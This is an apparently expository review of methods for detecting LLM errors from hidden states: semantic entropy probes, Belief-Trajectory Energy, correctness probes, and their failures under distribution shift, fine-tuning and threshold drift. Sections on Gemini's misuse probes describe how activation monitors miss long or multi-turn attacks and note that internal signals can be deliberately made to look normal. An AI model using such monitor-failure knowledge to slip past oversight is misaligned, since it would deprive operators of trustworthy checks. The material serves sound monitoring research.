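Larger models don't appear to make fewer repeated errors. Tan and colleagues compared Qwen2.5 models of 3 to 72 billion parameters and Llama models of 1 to 70 billion. The larger models made far fewer errors that varied between runs, but about as many that repeated, or slightly more. Suppose a small model makes 100 errors of each kind, while a larger one makes 20 that vary and 100 that repeat. Resampling can help find half of the small model's errors but only a sixth of the larger model's. A second model may catch some of the repeated errors. Llama-3.1-70B repeated the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B repeated one.

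Repeated errors matter most when an operator can tolerate few mistakes. Phillips and colleagues chose a target error rate, set the highest entropy cutoff that met it on a calibration set, and withheld every answer above the cutoff. With Ministral 8B on biomedical questions, the actual error rate stayed well above targets of 15% or less. If, for example, 20% of the answers with zero entropy are wrong, even the strictest cutoff leaves an error rate of 20%, unless the system refuses to answer at all. Phillips and colleagues tested only short answers, and they caution that larger models may behave differently.

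### Predicting semantic entropy from one run

A semantic entropy probe estimates from hidden states whether a model's answers to a question would vary in meaning across repeated runs. To train one, Kossen and colleagues had the model answer each question once and saved a hidden state from that run. They then drew ten more answers at temperature 1, computed their semantic entropy and labelled it high or low. They trained a logistic regression to predict this label from the hidden state. Training the probe takes many extra runs but no answer key, and using it takes almost no computation.

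The probes predicted high semantic entropy with an AUROC of roughly 0.7 to 0.95, depending on the model and questions. They worked almost as well at the last token of the prompt, before the model had written anything, as at the end of the answer. Hidden states therefore contain information about how much the answers would vary.

Kossen and colleagues tested whether the probe was only reacting to the type of question. They gave Llama-2-7B a passage containing the answer to each trivia question, which raised the model's accuracy from 26% to 78% and lowered its semantic entropy from 1.84 to 0.50. The probe's estimate of semantic entropy also fell, even though it had been trained without such passages. On biomedical questions, however, the probe may have relied on recognising the question type, because many of them called for a yes or no, and such answers vary little in meaning.

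The probes were worse than full semantic entropy at finding wrong answers, and they share its weakness with repeated errors. When a model gives the same wrong date ten times, the training label is "low", so the probe is trained to predict low uncertainty for that hidden state. A logged probe score predicts what resampling would have shown, and an investigator who still has the model and the prompt can check that prediction by resampling.

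### How the prediction changes from layer to layer

A language model normally turns only its final layer's hidden state into token probabilities. The logit lens applies the same conversion to earlier layers, giving a series of provisional predictions for each token. The model never uses these intermediate probabilities, so calling them its "beliefs", as some researchers do, is an interpretation.

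Ying, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Belief-Trajectory Energy*, measure how much these predictions change. If h⁽ˡ⁾ is the hidden state after layer l, the provisional prediction is

p⁽ˡ⁾ = softmax(W · norm(h⁽ˡ⁾))

where norm is the model's final rescaling step and W is the matrix that produces the logits. Belief-Trajectory Energy (BTE) is the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the predictions of neighbouring layers:

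BTE = ½ Σ p ln(p / m) + ½ Σ q ln(q / m)

Here p and q are the two predictions, m is their average, and each sum runs over the vocabulary. BTE is zero if the predictions are identical and at most ln 2, about 0.69. If one layer splits its probability evenly between 1492 and 1494 and the next gives them 0.9 and 0.1, the BTE of that step is 0.10. Adding the same amount to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, so it does not affect BTE.

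Averaging over the tokens of a response gives one number per layer, or 32 numbers for Llama-3.1-8B. These take little space to store but a lot of computation to produce. Each provisional prediction requires multiplying a 4,096-number hidden state by a matrix with about 128,000 rows, which takes about 525 million multiplications. Doing this 32 more times per token adds about 17 billion multiplications to the roughly 8 billion of an ordinary pass, which roughly triples the total. So an operator would probably compute BTE during a replay or on a small sample of traffic.

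Ying and colleagues first tested whether BTE rises with difficulty. They had Llama-3.1-8B read problems from four sets of mathematics and reasoning tasks, each problem followed by its official solution, and averaged BTE over the middle quarter of the layers. The rank correlation between BTE and labelled difficulty ranged from 0.33 to 0.66. Because the model didn't write the solutions itself, this experiment can't show whether BTE distinguishes a model's right answers from its wrong ones.

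The result also depends on which layers the researcher reads. On StepGame, a set of spatial puzzles, BTE's correlation with difficulty was 0.65 in the middle layers but −0.91 in the last eight. In Ying and colleagues' figures, BTE rose with difficulty in all five comparisons in both the middle layers and the first eight, though usually more weakly in the first eight. They nevertheless describe the middle layers as the only group with this pattern. When they disrupted the responses but not the problems, BTE tended to fall in the middle layers and rise in the last ones. A low middle-layer reading could therefore come from an easy problem or a disrupted response.

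BTE also depends on how the reading model was trained. Three of five models had lower BTE on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, than on the easier school problems of GSM8K. Ying and colleagues suspected that familiarity with competition problems lowered BTE, so they trained Llama-3.1-8B further on competition solutions. Middle-layer BTE fell by 22% on MATH-500 and 17% on GSM8K. This suggests that BTE may be better evidence of familiar input than of correctness, although Ying and colleagues leave a systematic test of BTE as a measure of familiarity to future work.

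Their other experiments used the layer readings to identify who had written a text. A classifier using the 32 numbers from Qwen-3.5-9B distinguished human peer reviews from machine-written ones with an AUROC of 0.998. The method was much less reliable on reviews by models missing from the training data. A Llama-based version trained on reviews by three older models scored only 0.109 on reviews by Claude Opus 5, which means it usually rated the human review in a pair as more machine-like. An operator who trains a classifier on layer readings should expect to retrain it when the models writing the text change.

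### Change from token to token

Adeseye and colleagues tracked four small models as they answered TruthfulQA questions at temperature zero. Between the first and last fifth of an answer, average token entropy fell from 0.528 to 0.002 in the DeepSeek model and from 0.865 to 0.477 in Llama. It rose from 0.508 to 0.996 in Gemma and from 0.245 to 0.500 in Qwen. Attention became more spread out in all four models, including the two whose token entropy fell.

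The DeepSeek model's predictions became the most settled. It also had the highest proportion of what Adeseye and colleagues call accurately classified best answers, though this was only 21%. The comparison is difficult to interpret because DeepSeek's answers averaged 26 tokens, so a fifth of an answer is about five tokens, while Llama's averaged 360. These figures are also averages for whole models, so they can't show whether a model's settled answers are right more often than its unsettled ones.

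Adeseye and colleagues also associate uncertainty with drift, the distance the hidden state moves from one token to the next. Gemma had the highest output entropy and a drift of 1,601, compared with 9.7 for Llama. But Gemma's hidden states are also far larger, with an average length of 6,420 compared with 13.1 for Llama. As a share of that length, drift is lowest in Gemma, at 25%, compared with 49% in DeepSeek, 53% in Qwen and 74% in Llama. Operators should therefore divide drift by the length of the hidden state before comparing models.

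### From a settled prediction to a right answer

Treating a settled internal trajectory as evidence of reliability involves two inferences. The first is that the answer would have stayed the same in other runs. Semantic entropy probes give this some support, because they use hidden states to predict variation between samples. But those probes are trained on the results of resampling. BTE and drift are simple measures of movement, and neither has comparable support in these experiments.

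The second inference, that a stable answer is correct, fails when a model repeats the same error. Training could make this failure more common. Ying and colleagues reduced BTE by training a model on correct solutions, but training on many texts that repeat a misconception would probably also make the model's predictions settle with little revision.

The theory of dynamical systems, the mathematics of how systems change over time, has a stricter test of stability, which is whether a small disturbance grows or shrinks. For a language model, a researcher could add a small vector to an early hidden state, run the next L layers with and without it, and compute

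λ = (1/L) ln(final difference / initial difference)

This is a finite version of the Lyapunov exponent. If a difference of 0.01 shrinks to 0.001 over 32 layers, λ is −0.07, and a negative value means the computation damps the disturbance. To calculate λ, the researcher needs either a second, disturbed run or derivatives computed from the weights, in addition to the stored hidden states.

An answer can be wrong even when λ is negative. A model that gave 1492 as the date of every treaty could damp every disturbance completely. A useful model also has to respond to some small changes in the prompt. If the user replaces "Tordesillas" with "Zaragoza", a later treaty between Spain and Portugal, the date should change from 1494 to 1529.

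### The stability of the surrounding system

A stable model can be part of an unstable system. Suppose a shop's agent looks up an order and decides whether to give a refund. If an investigator runs the recorded prompt ten times and the model refuses the refund each time, it is stable on that prompt. But the prompt includes the database's reply. If the database sometimes returns an outdated delivery date, the same customer could get a refund an hour later. Rerunning the recorded prompt can't reveal this instability because the database's reply stays the same.

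Software around the model can also hide its instability. If the model refuses the refund in 80% of runs and the system takes a majority vote of five runs, the system refuses it 94% of the time. The vote makes the decision more consistent whether or not refusal is right.

To test the whole system, the operator has to repeat the task from the start, including the searches and database calls, as Rabanser and colleagues did in their agent tests. The log of any stability test should list what stayed fixed, such as the model version, the prompt and the tool results, and what varied. Ten matching answers to a fixed prompt are evidence about how the model responds to that prompt, but the operator needs separate tests of the parts of the system that produced the prompt.

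## Predicting correctness from hidden states

A correctness probe uses a model's hidden state to estimate the probability that its answer is correct. Because the probe is trained on answers labeled right or wrong, it might detect an error that the model repeats every time, which resampling can't expose. Probes are fairly accurate on questions like those in their training data but often fail on others, and an update to the model can make them unreliable without any visible error.

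### Building a probe

One of the early correctness probes was SAPLMA, which Azaria and Mitchell introduced in 2023. As Dubanowska, Żelaszczyk and colleagues (2025) explain in *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution*, SAPLMA's developers found signs of truth and falsehood in hidden states and suggested that a model may "know" when it is making something up. An operator who wanted a probe for questions about historical dates could build one as follows:

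1. Have the model answer several thousand questions, and save its hidden states.
2. Mark each answer right or wrong against a reference. For code, the operator can run tests instead.
3. Divide the questions into training, development and test sets. All answers to one question must go into the same set, or the probe can score well by recognising questions it has already seen.
4. Choose a token position. The last prompt token allows a prediction before the model writes anything, while the last answer token also reflects what it wrote.
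5. Fit a logistic regression for each layer on the training set, and keep the layer with the highest AUROC on the development set. *LUMOS* (2026) uses this procedure.
6. Set a threshold on the development set, for instance one that flags 5% of right answers, and measure the result once on the test set. The development score of the winning layer is likely to be too flattering, because it is the best of many.

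A logistic regression multiplies each number in the hidden state h by a weight, adds the results and converts the sum into a probability:

p = σ(w · h + b), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ)

Training adjusts the weights w and the constant b to minimise the average of −ln p for right answers and −ln(1 − p) for wrong ones. It usually adds a penalty for large weights, called regularisation, because thousands of weights can fit chance patterns in the training data. The risk score is 1 − p.

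The probe adds almost no computation. Each hidden state in Llama-3.1-8B has 4,096 numbers, so the probe uses 4,096 multiplications, compared with about 8 billion for the model's pass over one token. The probe's weights fit in 16 KB.

Classifiers more complex than linear ones don't seem to help much. *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift* (2026) found that the hidden states of true and hallucinated text differ mainly in their averages, a difference that a linear classifier can use directly. A properly regularised logistic regression outperformed more complex designs. However, the study used paired examples and reports that its findings don't carry over directly to text a model generates freely. An operator should therefore train a probe on answers the model itself wrote.

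A probe's predicted probabilities depend on the mix of right and wrong answers in its training data. *LUMOS* trains its probes on one right and one wrong answer per question, so half the training answers are wrong. If 90% of answers in live traffic are right, and nothing else has changed, an answer to which such a probe assigns a 0.5 probability of being right actually has a probability of 0.9. The ranking of answers stays the same, but the operator has to recalibrate the probabilities.

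### Results on familiar questions

Probes perform well when the test questions resemble the training questions. *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026) reports a probe that uses the hidden state at the last prompt token to predict whether the model's first attempt at a program will pass its tests. The probe had an average AUROC of 0.88 over 50 random splits of the tasks, compared with 0.66 for a prediction based on prompt length. An operator could use such a score to send a difficult task to a stronger model before the first model generates an answer.

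*PARALLAX* (2026) compared 22 detection methods on 12 models. On answers the models generated during the test, the supervised probes, including SAPLMA, reached an AUROC of 0.91 and averaged 0.88 across the models. Every method that didn't use correctness labels, including semantic entropy probes, scored near chance. These results suggest that labelling answers, the most laborious part of building a probe, is hard to avoid.

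Customers of a closed model can pass its answers through an open model and probe the open model instead. *Grounding Probes* (2026) tested such an "observer" on responses from six models and reports an AUROC of 0.924 on the pooled responses, but the six separate AUROCs average 0.896. The models' hallucination rates ranged from 9% to 56%, so a detector can raise its pooled AUROC just by giving higher risk scores to responses from the models that hallucinate more. The separate figures are more relevant to an operator who runs a single model.

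### Which reasoning errors a probe misses

An overall AUROC doesn't show which kinds of error a probe catches. In *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026) studied this on about 36,000 hard mathematics problems, using Qwen3 models of 4 and 8 billion parameters that reason before they answer. Their probe was a small transformer that read the hidden states of two layers at successive steps of the reasoning.

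To classify each wrong attempt, they restarted the model from various points in its reasoning, usually 8 or 16 times per point, and counted how often it reached the right answer. They sorted the errors into three groups:

- In a capability gap, the success rate was never above 10%, even from the start of the problem.
- In a mid-trace failure, the model had a better chance at first, but the rate fell to 10% or less partway through and stayed there.
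- In a near miss, a right answer remained within reach at every point they checked.

The probe had an AUROC of 0.81 for both models. A classifier that used only features of the text, such as the number of sentences and how often the model backtracked, reached 0.78 for the 4B model and 0.77 for the 8B model. Both differences are smaller than 0.05, the minimum that Subhnil and colleagues had decided in advance to count as evidence that the probe used information in the hidden states.

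They counted an error as missed if the probe gave the final answer at least a 50% chance of being right.

| Type of error | Missed, 4B model | Missed, 8B model |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gap | 72% | 80% |
| Mid-trace failure | 71% | 81% |
| Near miss | 49% | 47% |

The probe was well calibrated despite these high miss rates, with an expected calibration error of about 0.02. This is possible because most of the answers were right. If 80% of answers are right, for example, a probe that gives every answer an 80% chance of being right is perfectly calibrated but misses every wrong answer at a 50% cutoff.

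The pattern matters for a system that retries flagged answers. The probe is best at finding near misses, which another attempt may well fix, and it fails to flag most of the problems the model can't solve at all. For those problems, the operator needs a stronger model or a person but usually gets no warning.

A different training design might change which errors the probe misses. Subhnil and colleagues trained another probe on the success rates from the restarts instead of on final answers. They compared the two probes on pairs of one random mid-trace failure and one random near miss. For the 8B model, the original probe rated the mid-trace failure as more likely to be correct in 76% of pairs, compared with only 40% for the new probe. Both probes read the same hidden states, but they differed in more than their training labels, so the labels may not explain the whole reversal.

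The probes also couldn't reliably show where the reasoning went wrong. A probe trained to find the failing step in a 4B model's trace came within two steps of it in 46.3% of cases. A rule that guessed a late step from the length of the trace did so in 46.9%, and it matched or beat the probe in all ten runs. The labels for the failing step were noisy because they relied on success rates estimated from a handful of restarts. Still, a sudden change in a step-by-step probe score isn't reliable evidence of where the error occurred.

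### Probes in a production system

Google has deployed probes in public versions of Gemini to detect misuse rather than wrong answers. Their design was informed by *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, in which Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained probes to recognise requests for help with cyberattacks in prompts sent to Gemini 2.5 Flash. The deployment is good evidence that probes are fast enough, and use little enough compute, for a large service. It shows little about how well probes predict correctness, because whether a prompt asks for an attack doesn't depend on the model's answer.

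Kramár and colleagues trained most of their probes on short prompts, because long ones are expensive to process, and then tested them on prompts that averaged over 900,000 tokens. The standard designs failed. The simplest one applies a linear probe to every token and averages the results:

f = (1/n) Σⱼ w · xⱼ

Here n is the number of tokens and xⱼ is the hidden state of token j. Suppose a prompt of 900,000 tokens contains a 100-token attack. If each attack token scores 5 and every other token scores −1, the average is −0.999, almost the same as for a harmless prompt. An attention probe gives more weight to the tokens that seem relevant, but its weights must sum to 1, so a very long text can still dilute the weight on those tokens.

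Taking the highest score instead of the average prevents dilution but creates more chances for false alarms. If each of 900,000 positions independently had a one-in-a-million chance of a false alarm, 59% of harmless prompts of that length would trigger one. Kramár and colleagues selected a compromise for further experiments, a design trained on short prompts alone. It computes an attention-weighted average within each window of ten tokens and then takes the highest of these averages.

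| Probe design | Long attacks missed | Harmless long prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Linear, average over all tokens | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Attention | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| Linear, highest running average | 1.7% | 13.6% |
| MultiMax, highest-scoring tokens | 0.4% | 7.8% |
| Highest ten-token attention average | 3.0% | 1.2% |
| Attention, with long prompts in training | 1.3% | 1.2% |

Adding long prompts to the training data also solved the problem, but it made training 22 times as expensive. Neither solution dealt with every change in the input. The ten-token design still missed 26% of attacks spread over several turns of conversation.

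The best threshold for production depends on how harmful each kind of mistake is. Kramár and colleagues gave a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times the weight of a missed attack, because attacks are rare and nearly all users are harmless. They chose the threshold that minimised the weighted error on validation data. They also used two thresholds to combine a probe with a language model. The probe classifies the clear cases, and the uncertain ones, about 8% of the total, go to Gemini 2.5 Flash. The combination made fewer errors than either alone, although the uncertainty in these estimates is large. In their main results, Gemini 2.5 Flash has the lowest weighted error, at 2.0%, compared with 2.6% for the ten-token probe, although Kramár and colleagues say in places that their best probes outperform language models. The probe costs less than a ten-thousandth as much to run.

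### Moving a probe to other data

Correctness probes have a similar problem when the type of question changes. Dubanowska and colleagues trained detectors on RAGTruth, a collection of responses based on supplied material, and then tested them on SQuAD, a set of reading-comprehension questions. They included two specialised detectors, SAPLMA and ReDeEP, as well as simple classifiers. These are the AUROCs for Llama-2-7B:

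| Detector | RAGTruth | SQuAD |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.80 | 0.51 |
| SAPLMA | 0.75 | 0.55 |
| ReDeEP | 0.73 | 0.52 |
| Sparse autoencoder features | 0.71 | 0.48 |
| Random forest | 0.70 | 0.50 |

Even the RAGTruth scores came partly from a shortcut. One of the three tasks in RAGTruth is to turn structured data into prose, and Llama-2-7B hallucinated in 86% of those responses, compared with 52% when it answered questions and 46% when it wrote summaries. A rule that flagged all the structured-data responses and no others had an AUROC of 0.71. A probe trained to recognise the task from the hidden states scored 1.0. When Dubanowska and colleagues looked at each task separately, the logistic regression's AUROC dropped from 0.80 to between 0.64 and 0.69.

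Probes for code may also rely on the type of task. *Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?* (Campos, Klassert and Ulges, 2026) tested whether predictors of program correctness transferred between a set of programming puzzles and a set of practical tasks. They transferred fairly well, but largely because they identified problems that the model tends to fail. They were much worse at distinguishing correct from incorrect programs for the same problem. An operator could use such a score to decide which tasks need more testing, but not to choose the best of several candidate programs.

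Campos and colleagues also asked the model whether each program was correct and tried to predict whether its verdict was right. No method did this reliably when the benchmark changed. One method helped when only the programming language changed. It copied parts of a hidden state from one input to another to find the part that controls the model's verdict, then trained a probe on that part alone. For Qwen3-Coder-30B, the probe's AUROC averaged 0.04 higher than that of the best method without the copying step. The improvement was inconsistent for gpt-oss-20b.

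The direction in a model's hidden states that separates right answers from wrong ones can differ between datasets. *The Confidence Manifold* reports that a probe trained on TruthfulQA had an AUROC of 0.39–0.66 on three other sets of questions and 0.18–0.47 on HaluEval, a benchmark of hallucinated answers. A new probe trained on HaluEval reached 0.99, so HaluEval contained a strong signal that the first probe missed. The two probes' weight vectors were almost perpendicular. An AUROC of 0.18 means that the probe rated the right answer as riskier than the wrong one in 82% of pairs. Reversing its scores would make it a useful detector, but an operator would have to label some of the new answers to find that out.

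Some probes do transfer to other tasks. *Correctness Is a Direction* (2026) summarises earlier work in which probes transferred between similar tasks, such as different kinds of factual recall, but not between very different ones. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026), a probe trained on one kind of arithmetic had an AUROC of 0.96 on factual questions, while a probe trained on another kind transferred weakly. The instructions in the prompt also affected the result. Transfer sometimes works in only one direction. *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (2026) trained probes to predict how a model would verify its own answers. A probe trained on a logical-inference task scored 0.93 on trivia, but one trained on trivia scored only 0.59 on logical inference.

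Training on several datasets is the most promising way so far to improve transfer to new ones. *The Confidence Manifold* reports that training on three datasets together improved transfer to a held-out dataset in all five instruction-tuned models it tested, raising AUROC by 0.23 to 0.42 in three of them. An earlier master's thesis, *Hallucination Detection with the Internal Layers of LLMs* (Preiß, 2025), found that training on one benchmark and then another helped only in some cases.

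*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) proposes that these results are mixed because models have some truth-related directions that apply broadly and others that apply only in one domain. It recommends training probes on the most diverse data possible, but warns that even this may not cover every case. An operator should therefore label a few hundred answers from the system's own traffic and test the probe on those. A probe score is evidence of correctness only for inputs similar to the probe's test data, so anyone who relies on a score must also show that the case in question is similar.

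### When the model changes

A probe's weights apply only to the layer and model version it was trained on. If the probe is used on another layer or version whose hidden states have a different length, it can't run, so the mistake is obvious. If the length is the same, the probe will still produce a score, but the score may be meaningless.

Fine-tuning a model damages existing probes much more often than quantizing it does. In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) trained probes on two models to detect harmful requests, high-stakes situations, personal information and prompts likely to be refused, then changed the models without changing the probes. Quantization, which stores the weights in fewer bits, reduced AUROC by 0.05 or more in only 1–3% of cases. Fine-tuning did so in 43–54% of cases, and in 14% it left the probe with an AUROC below 0.70. Probes for personal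 information were the most fragile and those for refusals the least. The small rounding differences that Khatri measured are a minor problem compared with fine-tuning.

The information usually remained after fine-tuning but in a different direction, since new probes trained on the updated models recovered most of the lost performance. Duan also tried a repair that needs no labels. The operator runs the same texts through both versions of the model and learns a mapping that aligns the new hidden states with the old ones, so that the old probe works on them. This repaired all 111 damaged cases, but by a lenient criterion. A case counted as repaired if it recovered half the lost AUROC or if its AUROC rose back above 0.70.

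A probe can also keep its AUROC and become unusable, because AUROC doesn't depend on the threshold. Suppose harmless prompts' scores follow a bell curve, and the operator sets the threshold 2.33 standard deviations above their average, so that 1% of them exceed it. If an update raises every score by 1.3 standard deviations, 15% of harmless prompts will exceed the threshold. Harmful prompts' scores rise by the same amount, so the ranking and the AUROC don't change.

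Shire and Kim (2026) studied a very similar case in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*. They tested safety probes on 16 updates of public models, with thresholds intended to flag 1% of harmless prompts. In the worst case, the false alarm rate rose from 1.01% to 15.12%, or from about 10,000 to 151,000 false alarms a day for a service with a million harmless daily requests. The rate at least doubled in eight of nine cases in their first set of tests. In the second set, it at least doubled in two of nine and at least halved in one. AUROC changed by no more than 0.0058 in any of these cases, and Duan's criteria, which are based on AUROC, flagged none of them.

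An operator who has kept the harmless prompts that originally set the threshold can run them through the updated model and choose a new threshold. This brought the false-alarm rate back to its target in all nine cases of the first set. Aligning the hidden states usually did not, so an operator who uses Duan's repair should also reset the threshold. Shire and Kim cite concurrent work in which resetting succeeded only when the stored prompts came from the same population as those behind the original threshold. Even with 1,000 prompts, a 1% threshold depends on only the ten highest scores, and chance alone can easily put the true false-alarm rate anywhere between about 0.4% and 1.6%.

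Correctness probes need more work after a model update than these safety probes do. A request for help with an attack is still harmful after the update, so the old labels remain valid. But the updated model may answer an old question differently, and the old grade applies only to the old answer. The operator has to generate and grade new answers before resetting the probe's threshold.

### What to store beside each score

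A stored score of 0.83 is hard to interpret a year later unless the reader knows which probe produced it and how often answers with similar scores were right. With each score, the operator should record the probe and model versions, the token position and the threshold in use. The score itself is more useful than a record of whether the probe flagged the answer, because an investigator who finds that the threshold was faulty can apply a corrected one to the old scores.

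Other items need storing only once per version:

- the probe's weights, its layer, any constants used to rescale the hidden states, and the rule for combining scores from several tokens
- the model's exact weights, including any quantization or fine-tuning
- the validation questions, answers and labels, with the date and source of each set
- the AUROC, calibration, false-alarm rate and base rate measured on that data

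The validation set is the most important of these, because the other measurements can be recomputed from it. It also lets an outsider judge whether the operator tested the probe on cases like the one under investigation. If the operator validated the probe on trivia questions and the incident involved a legal contract, the score is weak evidence whether it is high or low. People can also deliberately make internal signals look normal, so a low risk score is weaker evidence when someone had a reason to evade the probe.

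## How much hidden states add to what the output already shows

The case for recording hidden states depends on how much they improve error detection when added to the information the operator already has, which is the prompt, the answer and often the token probabilities. A correctness probe on hidden states may have an AUROC of 0.90, but a detector that uses only the existing information might also reach 0.90. If the two detectors miss the same errors, recording hidden states gains the operator nothing.

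### Conditional gain

Li, Ma and Wang (2026), in *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses*, call this improvement the conditional gain:

Δ = AUROC(S + H) − AUROC(S)

Here S is the output-side information and H is the hidden states. Both AUROCs must be computed on the same answers, with the same training and test split.

A probe's AUROC alone doesn't show how much the probe adds to an output-side detector. Suppose both have an AUROC of 0.80. If they rank every answer identically, combining them still gives 0.80, so the conditional gain is zero. If their scores are normally distributed and their errors are independent, the best combination reaches 0.88, a gain of 0.08.

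Hidden states almost certainly contain some of the same information as the output, because the model computes its token probabilities from its last hidden state. A probe can partly reconstruct the model's confidence from hidden states without finding anything new. It can also pick up the topic or length of an answer, which the text already shows.

The gain also depends on how good the output-side detector is. Many studies compare a trained probe with a simple confidence score not trained on the task. For a stronger comparison, Li and colleagues trained the output-side detector on the same labeled answers as the probe.

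### Gains on two cybersecurity tasks

Li and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, both with weights compressed to 8 bits, on two tasks. In the open-ended task, the model read a description of an attack technique or a software weakness and gave its identifier in MITRE ATT&CK or CWE, two public catalogues. An answer counted as wrong if it contained an identifier that does not exist, but a real identifier for the wrong technique counted as right, so this task measures fabrication more than correctness. The other task had about 1,750 multiple-choice questions, scored against an answer key.

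The output-side detector used five groups of information: the identifier or letter the model chose, surface features such as length, the words of the answer, the prompt, and confidence signals, including token probabilities and the agreement among repeated samples. Li and colleagues trained a logistic regression on each group and another to combine the five scores. To measure how much hidden states added, they gave the combining regression a sixth score, from a probe about 70% of the way through the model's layers, and changed nothing else.

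| Model and task | Output side alone | Hidden states alone | Both | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, identifiers | 0.9889 | 0.9438 | 0.9905 | 0.0016 |
| Llama, identifiers | 0.9712 | 0.9148 | 0.9752 | 0.0040 |
| Qwen, multiple choice | 0.8221 | 0.8292 | 0.8498 | 0.0277 |
| Llama, multiple choice | 0.7689 | 0.7916 | 0.8075 | 0.0387 |

The abstract gives gains of about 0.004 and 0.039, which match the Llama results, but Qwen's gains were smaller. A gain of 0.039 means that the combined detector correctly orders about four more out of every 100 random pairs of one wrong and one right answer, while a gain of 0.004 means four more out of every 1,000.

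The probes scored higher on identifiers than on multiple choice, but they added less to the output-side detector. On Qwen's identifiers that detector had an AUROC of 0.989, so even a perfect detector could have added only 0.011. It scored so high because the identifier alone gave an AUROC of 0.983. Qwen's 8,664 answers contained only 889 distinct identifiers, and many appeared in both the training and test data, so a classifier could probably learn which ones were fake in training and recognise them in the test data.

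Li and colleagues also divided the identifiers into five groups and tested each detector on a group left out of its training data. The output-side AUROC for Qwen fell to 0.81, and the gain from hidden states rose to 0.029. They treat this as a separate task because the new split also changed the labels and the hidden states. Still, the result suggests that the earlier gain on identifiers was tiny largely because the data was repetitive, which might not be true for a service answering varied questions.

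The two tasks look more alike when the gain is measured as a share of the output-side detector's ranking mistakes. On identifiers, adding hidden states removed about 14% of those mistakes for both models. On multiple choice, it removed 16% for Qwen and 17% for Llama. Four cases are too few to establish a rule, but hidden states gave a modest, real improvement in all of them.

Li and colleagues improved the probe for Qwen's identifiers by turning each identifier into a sentence stating that the identifier exists, then training the probe on the hidden states of those sentences. The probe's own AUROC rose from 0.944 to 0.978, but the conditional gain rose only from 0.0016 to 0.0043.

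Weakening the output-side detector had a far larger effect. When Li and colleagues removed its confidence signals on multiple-choice questions, Qwen's output-side AUROC fell from 0.820 to 0.568, and the gain from adding hidden states rose from 0.029 to 0.257. The hidden states were unchanged, and the combined detector was slightly worse. A large reported gain is therefore hard to interpret without the AUROC of the output-side detector alone.

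The gain from hidden states can also depend on how much of the reply the output-side detector is given. In the main multiple-choice analysis, the detector was given only the wording of the option the model chose, and the gain for Llama was 0.060. Llama usually explained its choice, and giving the detector the whole reply cut the gain to 0.039. Qwen usually replied with a single letter, so its gain barely changed.

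For many operators, these figures could understate the gain from hidden states. The confidence signals included agreement among six responses to each question, and few services generate six responses to every request. Li and colleagues did not test a detector that used token probabilities without repeated samples. The figures could also be too high, because their detector represented text by counting words and short strings of characters, and a language model reading the same text might find more of the errors.

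### Removing confidence from a probe's score

Another way to look for new information is to keep the probe and subtract whatever the model's confidence explains. Carmichael (2026), in *Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers*, did this with a different target, the loss on each token as models read Wikipedia articles. The loss is −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. It measures how unexpected the text was rather than whether it was false, so it is high for a true but unexpected statement and can be low for a familiar misconception.

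Carmichael used partial correlation, which measures how far two quantities still vary together after a third has been accounted for. With one control variable c, the partial correlation of x and y is

r(x, y | c) = (r(x, y) − r(x, c) r(y, c)) / √[(1 − r(x, c)²)(1 − r(y, c)²)]

Suppose a probe's score correlates with loss at 0.5, and both correlate with the model's uncertainty at 0.6. Controlling for uncertainty, the partial correlation between the score and loss is (0.5 − 0.36) / 0.64, or about 0.22. More than half of the original correlation came from uncertainty that the operator could have read from the token probabilities.

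Carmichael calculated a rank correlation, controlling for the probability of the most likely token and the length of the hidden state. On the smallest GPT-2 model, these controls reduced the correlation from 0.514 to 0.289. Across 14 models in six families, they reduced it by 60.3% on average, with a range of 44% to 76%.

These controls leave out much of what the logits contain. For Qwen2.5-7B, they reduced the correlation by 63%, from 0.650 to 0.240. Adding the entropy of the output distribution reduced it to 0.103, or by 84% in total. The average of 60.3% may therefore understate how much a probe's score overlaps with a full record of the output probabilities.

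What remained after the two standard controls was 0.263 for Qwen2.5-3B but 0.091 for Llama-3.2-3B, a model of similar size. Carmichael regards anything below 0.15 as close to the limit of detection.

Carmichael used Pythia, a family of open models whose developers trained every size with nearly the same procedure, to separate the effect of a model's design from that of its training data. Three Pythia runs with 24 layers and 16 attention heads scored about 0.10, while the other six scored between 0.21 and 0.38. One of the three, with 1.4 billion parameters, predicted text better than the 1-billion-parameter model but scored 0.106, compared with 0.246 for the smaller model.

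Both of those models scored about 0.3 early in training, so the larger one lost a signal it once had. Its score fell to 0.11, rose to 0.21 and ended at 0.11, while the smaller model's score fell to 0.13 before recovering. Stopping training at a different point could therefore have changed the comparison.

The paper's title seems too strong for this evidence. Mistral 7B and Llama-3.1-8B have the same width and the same number of layers and attention heads, yet they scored 0.313 and 0.093. Carmichael accepts that the training recipe matters too. An operator can't infer the value of hidden states from a model's size or design and would have to measure it on the exact model, and again after further training.

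Carmichael also tested whether the remaining signal could find wrong answers. Three instruction-tuned models answered questions from SQuAD, a medical exam and TruthfulQA. A probe trained on Wikipedia text and a confidence monitor based on token probabilities each flagged the 20% of answers they scored as riskiest. The abstract reports that the probe caught about one in eight of the confident errors that the monitor missed. The detailed results instead give the figure as a share of all errors. In seven of the nine combinations of model and task, 10.9–13.4% of all errors were flagged only by the probe, and in the other two, 6.6% and 4.1% were.

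A monitor that flags answers at random would produce similar numbers. If confidence catches 35% of the errors, flagging a random 20% of answers would catch a fifth of the remaining 65%, or 13% of all errors. Carmichael calculated a random baseline of 13.0% for GPT-2 on ordinary text, where the probe reached 14.9%, but did not calculate one for the question-answering tasks. So the "one in eight" figure is not evidence that the probe found wrong answers better than chance. Running both monitors also means reviewing up to 40% of the answers, and Carmichael reports that answers flagged by confidence were wrong more often than those flagged by the probe at every flag rate tested.

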